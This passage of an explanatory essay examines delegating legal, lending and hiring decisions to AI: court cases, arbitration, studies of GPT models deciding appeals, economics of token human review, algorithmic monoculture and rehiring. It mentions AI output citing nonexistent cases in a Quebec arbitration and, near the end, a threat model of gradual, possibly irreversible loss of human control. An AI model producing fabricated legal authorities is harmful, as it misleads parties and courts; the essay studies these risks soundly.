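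The court had good reason not to depend on that distinction, because the losing party is entitled to a decision that the arbitrator has checked against the law, and he couldn't have checked it against cases that didn't exist. The court limited its ruling, so an award may survive if the arbitrator made minor use of AI or if the false references concerned a side issue. Ordinary legal mistakes don't justify setting aside an award in Quebec, so the same wrong answer might have stood if the arbitrator had reached it by misreading real cases.

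### A judge can't be sued for it

In the United States, T. Matthew Phillips sued a Nevada family court judge, alleging that she had relied "wholly" on AI to rule in his case. Judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts, but Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought isn't one. On 12 August 2026 a federal court dismissed the lawsuit, reasoning that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the dispute concerned a case before the judge.

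Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, writes that nothing in the decision supports the claim that the judge used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes that the court didn't decide whether judges may have AI write their rulings. It decided only that Phillips couldn't sue the judge for allegedly doing so. A party who suspects that a machine wrote a ruling can still appeal or complain to a disciplinary body.

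Immunity protects judges from retaliation by people who lose, and there is a good case for keeping it. But it also means that a judge who unlawfully lets software decide doesn't risk having to pay damages, as a bank might. She risks a reversal, a reprimand or harm to her reputation, but only if someone can prove what happened.

### What consent and small stakes change

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, introduced an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes that don't need witnesses. Both sides have to agree to use it. The AI summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries. The AI then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises.

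Arbitrators have signed other people's drafts before. Milo, the South African lawyer who describes the system, once wrote the first draft of an award when he was a young assistant to an arbitrator. The losing company tried to have the award overturned after it saw his hours on the bill. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. The court said the test was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

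If the parties consent to the use of AI, the complaint that succeeded in Quebec, that a machine had done the work of the person they chose, does not arise. They also see the AI's summary of their case before it drafts a decision, which is a check that most applicants for loans or benefits never get. If the AI has overlooked an invoice, the builder can point it out at once.

Small stakes change the economics. Suppose that an arbitrator charges $300 an hour and needs eight hours to write an award but only two to review a draft. The draft saves $1,800. If it also makes the award wrong in 5 more cases out of every 100, then with $10,000 in dispute the wronged parties lose an average of $500 per case. Two builders could sensibly accept that. With C$1,225,000 in dispute, as in Quebec, the same increase in errors would cost about C$61,000 per case, and saving six hours of an arbitrator's time would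 be a poor reason to risk it. (The fees and error rates are invented.)

Consent means less when one side writes the terms. Two construction companies can bargain over how to settle a dispute, but someone who needs a flat or a phone contract can usually only accept the standard form. The explicit-consent exception in Article 22 has the same weakness. Even when both parties agree, they can't always waive the requirement for a human decision-maker. Mayer Brown notes that under French law only a natural person can serve as an arbitrator, so a French court might refuse to uphold an award that a machine decided, even if a person signed it.

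The association has kept a person in charge of the final judgment, but an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may rarely change the winner. The association could test whether arbitrators are deferring to the draft by having them decide a random sample of cases before they see it.

### How language models decide cases

Besides drafting, a language model can also choose which side wins a case. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Those researchers had varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic.

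Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Professional judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent, while law students in the earlier research had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran changed GPT-4o's instructions to try to make it decide more like the judges, but failed.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident, which 61 federal judges had also considered. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

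These results weaken the argument that courts should exclude AI because it can't apply the law. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and later models are more capable. But the experiments used written cases with settled facts. A trial judge has to decide who is telling the truth, and a family judge has to work out what a father can afford when he won't disclose his finances. The judges also knew the cases were hypothetical, so they may have worked less hard than they would on real ones.

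The judges' departures from the law were also not necessarily mistakes. Some judges may have misunderstood the rule, while others may have thought it gave an unjust result and looked for a way around it, much as judges in Virginia spared young offenders whom the risk score rated as dangerous. GPT-5's record is a reason to give it more cases if a legislature wants its rules applied exactly as written, but a reason to keep judges if the legislature relies on them to soften rules that work badly. Opperman's objection would apply either way, since it concerns a person's right to have a court consider the case, however accurate the machine is.

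### Why a signature is often the cheapest way to comply

An institution that must involve a person can choose between real review and a signature. Suppose real review costs $15 a case and a signature costs $1. If the penalty for a token review is $500 a case, signing is cheaper unless the chance of getting caught is above 2.8 percent. A regulator can raise that chance by asking for review times and planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, but if it looks only for a name on the form, the chance is close to zero. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, so weak detection is a bigger problem than small penalties. Some UK employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, which suggests that many institutions don't make this calculation at all.

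A legal requirement is much more likely to stop delegation when breaking it makes the decision worthless. The Quebec arbitrator's award lost its effect, and the clinic had more than a million dollars at stake and lawyers who could look up citations. Someone refused a phone contract has neither that much at stake nor lawyers to check the decision. Requirements also hold where the person deciding has the time and independence to disagree with the tool, which is why a judge's formal authority over bail means more than a Cigna doctor's authority over a batch of blood tests.

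Law can also speed automation. Equal-credit law gave American lenders a reason to prefer scorecards to hundreds of loan officers, and the UK's new rules list the safeguards a company needs to remove the person lawfully. Even the SCHUFA ruling could have this effect. If a score counts as the decision despite an officer's signature, the signature no longer keeps the decision outside Article 22. A bank that qualifies for the contract exception may then find it cheapest to remove the officers and hire a few people to handle appeals. The Commission's rewrite would make that easier, because the bank could claim the exception even if its officers were able to decide.

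## Does competition force others to follow, and can the step be undone?

If one bank lawfully removes its loan officers, its rivals may have to do the same or lose customers to a faster, cheaper competitor. Surveys suggest that most organisations still involve a person when they use AI to make decisions, so many of them have yet to face that choice.

### How far full automation has spread

Roy (2026), an analyst at the research company S&P Global, describes a survey in which 46 percent of organisations used AI for "decision optimization", meaning software that works out the best action within limits such as a budget. Another 43 percent planned to start within a year. Only 22 percent had a fully automated system that ran with little or no routine human involvement.

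It isn't clear whether the 22 percent is a share of all organisations or only of the users. Roy writes "of organizations", which would mean that nearly half of the users had automated fully. If it is a share of the users, only about 10 percent of all organisations had. The answers also come from individual employees, who in the 2025 edition were 1,006 midlevel and senior IT and business staff, according to S&P Global. An IT manager may not know how closely colleagues check the software's recommendations.

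Many of these decisions aren't about people. Roy's examples of safe uses include ordering stock and approving small expense claims, where a company can easily correct a mistake. Even as the models improved, the share of organisations that fully trusted their own AI's predictions fell from a quarter in 2023 to 17 percent in 2026. In a separate survey by the research company Gartner, described by Fortune (2026), about a third of executives expected autonomous AI to help people make decisions but not to make them independently.

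Hiring has gone further. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that more than 90 percent of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. They studied pymetrics, whose software scored 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and the software compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. It advised against 42 percent of applications, and employers typically rejected those without a person considering them, though an employer could still say in a survey that the software only makes recommendations.

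### The competitive argument

The argument that competition forces lenders to drop human review has four steps:

1. One lender stops having officers check the software's answers.
2. It charges less, or answers in minutes instead of the next day.
3. Borrowers who care about price or speed switch to it.
4. The other lenders lose business until they stop checking too.

Price competition puts little pressure on lenders to drop staff review when loans are large. The invented lender described earlier spends $12 in staff time on each of 10,000 applications and approves 7,000, so review costs about $17 per loan. Few borrowers would notice an extra $17 on a $10,000 car loan, but it is more than 8 percent of a $200 loan for a washing machine.

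Speed can matter even when loans are large. At a 5 percent error rate, review leaves this lender $60,000 a year better off after all its costs. If each loan earns $500, losing another 120 borrowers to a rival's instant answers, fewer than 2 percent of the total, cancels that gain. But if every lender then drops review, none has a speed advantage, and each has given up the $60,000.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a similar trap in which companies automate more than is good for their own profits. A company that replaces a worker with AI saves s. The worker then has less to spend, which costs the industry ℓ in sales. With N equal companies, the one that automated loses only ℓ/N, so it keeps automating until handing the next task to AI would cost s − ℓ/N. The companies would earn more together if they all stopped when that cost reached s − ℓ.

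Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI costs $30, so the saving, s, is $70. If displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay and spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry's lost sales, ℓ, are 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35. With many competitors, each company stops automating at almost $70 instead of $35, so in the model it automates about twice as many tasks. More competition and better AI both widen the gap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would close it.

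Loan reviewers are too few for their job losses to affect consumer spending. The model also leaves out wrong decisions, because it assumes that AI does each task as well as a person. But wrong decisions create a similar incentive, since a lender that drops human review keeps the whole saving while wrongly rejected applicants bear part of the harm.

Competition forces others to follow only if customers notice price and speed, and if errors are slow to appear or fall on someone else. If loans approved without human review started to default within months, rivals could wait to see the first lender's losses before following it. Hiring meets the second condition because an employer rarely learns that it rejected a good applicant.

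Car lending is a harder test, because bad loans cost the lender money. Khoei found large differences in automation both between lenders and within them, whereas decisive competition should have led lenders to similar levels. Keeping people does seem to lose lenders business. In National Mortgage News' *Turning Off Decision Engines Has Hurt Lending Volume*, an analyst argues that banks and credit unions hurt their own lending by going back to manual decisions after heavy losses, though some evidently thought the change was worth the lost business.

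Gartner's figures also cast doubt on the idea that companies must cut staff to keep up. According to Fortune, companies that reported high returns from autonomous systems had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those with small or negative returns. The cuts covered many kinds of work, so this is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

A benefits agency has no competitors, so it can wait five years to automate without losing claimants to a faster office. It automates because its budget is tight or because another agency's results look good, as when Kungsbacka tried to copy Trelleborg. But it also doesn't lose claimants when its software makes mistakes, so it lacks one of the signals that would make a lender reconsider.

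### When everyone uses the same software

Competition can also lead companies to buy the same software, which can make their decisions worse even if the software is better than their own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this with a model of two companies that each hire one person from the same pool. Each company ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or software that both can buy. The recruiters make independent mistakes, while the software gives both companies the same ranking. The companies hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

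Suppose there are three candidates, worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to an employer. In one version of the model, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order: half as likely for a recruiter, and 46 percent as likely for the software. The software is therefore slightly more accurate. It ranks the best candidate first 60 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a recruiter. With these invented figures, the average results are:

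| Who ranks the candidates | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Both companies use their own recruiters | $62,100 each |
| One uses the software, the other its recruiter | $63,800 with the software, $61,400 with the recruiter |
| Both companies use the software | $61,800 each |

Each company does better with the software whatever the other does, so both buy it. They then get worse hires than if both had kept their recruiters. Both companies miss the best candidate 12.7 percent of the time with the software, because when it underrates her, it does so for both. With two recruiters, the figure is 11.6 percent, because the second judges the remaining candidates independently.

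The loss here is only about half a percent, and it disappears if the software is much better than the recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4 percent and another, with three companies, with a loss of about 0.2 percent. In some versions of the model, sharing software does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that under fairly general conditions, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best the companies could achieve. The paper calls this reassuring, although it still allows a large loss in the worst case. The guarantee also weakens if the rankings are systematically biased.

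If employers all use the same software, it could also reject the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whichever software employers use. The runner-up for one job may also rank first for the next, once the person hired has left the pool. They take more seriously the objection that several different algorithms together contain more information than one, but a single system could combine them if that were practical.

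Their reply about exclusion is much weaker for lending, where the number of loans isn't fixed. If every bank uses the same score and cut-off, they all reject an applicant who falls below it, and nobody else gets a loan in her place.

Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, the software advised against hiring 4 percent of them for any of the ten, which is more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect by chance. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for all ten jobs, and the study didn't test whether pymetrics's games predict good work. In a simulation, though, every applicant got a recommendation from at least one of the company's models.

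Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Models may also share racial biases. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites evidence that racial discrimination varies greatly between American employers, so an applicant whom one employer treats unfairly may do better at another. If the employers use models with the same bias, however, she may face it wherever she applies.

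### What makes it hard to go back

Repeated rejection also increases the number of applications. An applicant would need to apply for 25 jobs to have less than a 0.1 percent chance of rejection by every pymetrics model, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. When people apply more widely, each employer has more applications to sort and needs the software more.

Jobs in the pymetrics data attracted an average of 2,404 applications each. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each application would need about 200 hours, or five working weeks, to review them for one job. The employer has also built its process around information that only the software can use, since a recruiter can't tell much from how someone played 12 games. Going back would therefore require CVs and interviews as well as more recruiters.

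Lenders face a different obstacle, the cost of replacing officers they have dismissed. Suppose the invented lender dismissed its officers when customers were impatient, but their review would once again gain it $60,000 a year. If recruiting and training new officers costs $150,000, the lender needs two and a half years to recover the money. It might reasonably decide not to replace its officers, even though it would keep them if it still had them.

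The new officers may also be worse at first. If they catch only 30 percent of the software's errors, review loses money until they improve.

Skills can disappear before a machine takes over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a trainee expects software to do underwriting in five years, she has little reason to learn it, and her employer has little reason to teach her. The shortage of underwriters then becomes another reason to automate.

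### Organisations that did go back

Several car lenders switched off automatic approvals when their losses rose in 2008, WardsAuto reported in May of that year. At Citizens Auto Finance, people were again making 99 percent of approval decisions. The software had not detected when applicants overstated their income or when someone with good credit was borrowing on behalf of someone else. A manager at another bank, BB&T, said that "the biggest cost of automation is the losses".

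But the lenders still let software reject applicants, which fits the earlier calculation that checking approvals was worth far more to a lender than checking refusals. People had taken back the decisions that were losing the lenders money, but nothing had changed for applicants whom the software wrongly refused. Citizens also planned to resume automatic approvals once it had fixed the problems. By 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders was replacing its human underwriters with software, according to Jansen and colleagues.

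Companies have recently reversed some job cuts too. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, as much work as 700 full-time staff. A little over a year later, its chief executive said the cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts when customers made more calls to its staff after an AI system started answering the phone. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) describes both cases.

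Ford's managers had relied increasingly on automated quality checks. Over three years, the company hired, promoted or brought back about 350 experienced engineers to find faults before parts reached the factory (SmarterArticles, *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You*, 2026). A Ford vice president said the company had "mistakenly" thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product (quoted in Illingworth, *The Work AI Handed Back*, 2026).

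Surveys suggest that employers often refill jobs they cut because of AI. Careerminds, a company that helps employers with layoffs, surveyed 600 human resources staff who had made job cuts in the previous year. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that about two thirds of the organisations that had cut jobs because of AI had already refilled at least a quarter of those jobs. Nearly a third spent more on restoring the jobs than they had saved by cutting them, according to The HR Digest.

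These figures probably overstate how often organisations take decisions back from AI. Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts will rehire for similar work by 2027, but it also thinks the wider economy influenced most recent cuts. Some companies may therefore be refilling jobs that AI never took over. Most known cases also involve customer service or quality control, where rehiring people doesn't necessarily return decisions to them. For example, an employee rehired to answer calls about refused refunds doesn't necessarily have the authority to approve a refund.

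Organisations also seem to stop AI projects more often before launch than after it. In energy and utility companies, 34 percent of recent AI projects ended early, but only 9 percent ended after launch, according to S&P Global (2026).

The car lenders, Klarna and Ford went back because they bore the losses themselves and saw them fairly quickly. Australia's government kept Robodebt for more than four years, during which the false debts looked like savings. An employer whose software rejects good applicants may never notice a loss, so it would be unlikely to go back even if doing so cost little.

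### Two views of the long run

Kulveit and colleagues fear that many small, sensible-looking delegations could add up to a permanent loss of human control, without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. A state that relies on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If machines do the work, that reason weakens, and voting and consumer choice may not be enough to replace it.

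Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that give AI more control. Companies that profit from automation can then use their money to influence the laws that might limit it, so losing control in one area makes it harder to keep control in others. They think the loss of control could become "effectively irreversible" and even lead to human extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

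The reluctant staff whom fraud software bypassed at Michigan's unemployment agency are a small example of the protection that people can provide. The claim that competition puts companies with more human oversight at a disadvantage has less support so far, because car lenders with very different amounts of human review have coexisted for years.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The criticism is reasonable, because people's loss of power could slow AI progress. If automation reduced consumer spending as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, companies might have less money to pay for better AI.

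In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting organisations to adopt it all take time. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They also want institutions to reform, and don't treat existing jobs and procedures as fixed.

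Mortgage lending has adopted decision tools slowly. About a third of new US mortgages still bypassed the two main systems almost 30 years after their release. A single organisation can move much faster, as Centrelink did with Robodebt. Slow adoption across an economy gives other agencies time to learn from a failure like Robodebt, but it doesn't protect claimants at the agency that moved first.

The two sides could agree that software will decide nearly every car loan. Narayanan and Kapoor could still call that human control if people set the rules, watch the results and change the system when it goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep the ability, or the incentive, to do so.

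Evidence for their view would include lenders with effective human review losing market share despite making better decisions, or agencies keeping software they know is faulty because nobody can do the work without it. Evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view would include lasting differences between competitors, spending on oversight that rises with the number of automated decisions, and organisations withdrawing faulty systems within months. The evidence so far is mixed. Car lenders fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but at the software company described earlier, reviewers couldn't keep up with the code.

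A regulator could test whether banks are able to return decisions to staff by asking them to switch off their software for a day each quarter and decide applications without it. If the staff got through only 5 percent of the usual number, the bank would know that it couldn't make the switch quickly, regardless of its emergency plan. It would also learn whether its staff still made good decisions, while it had time to train them.
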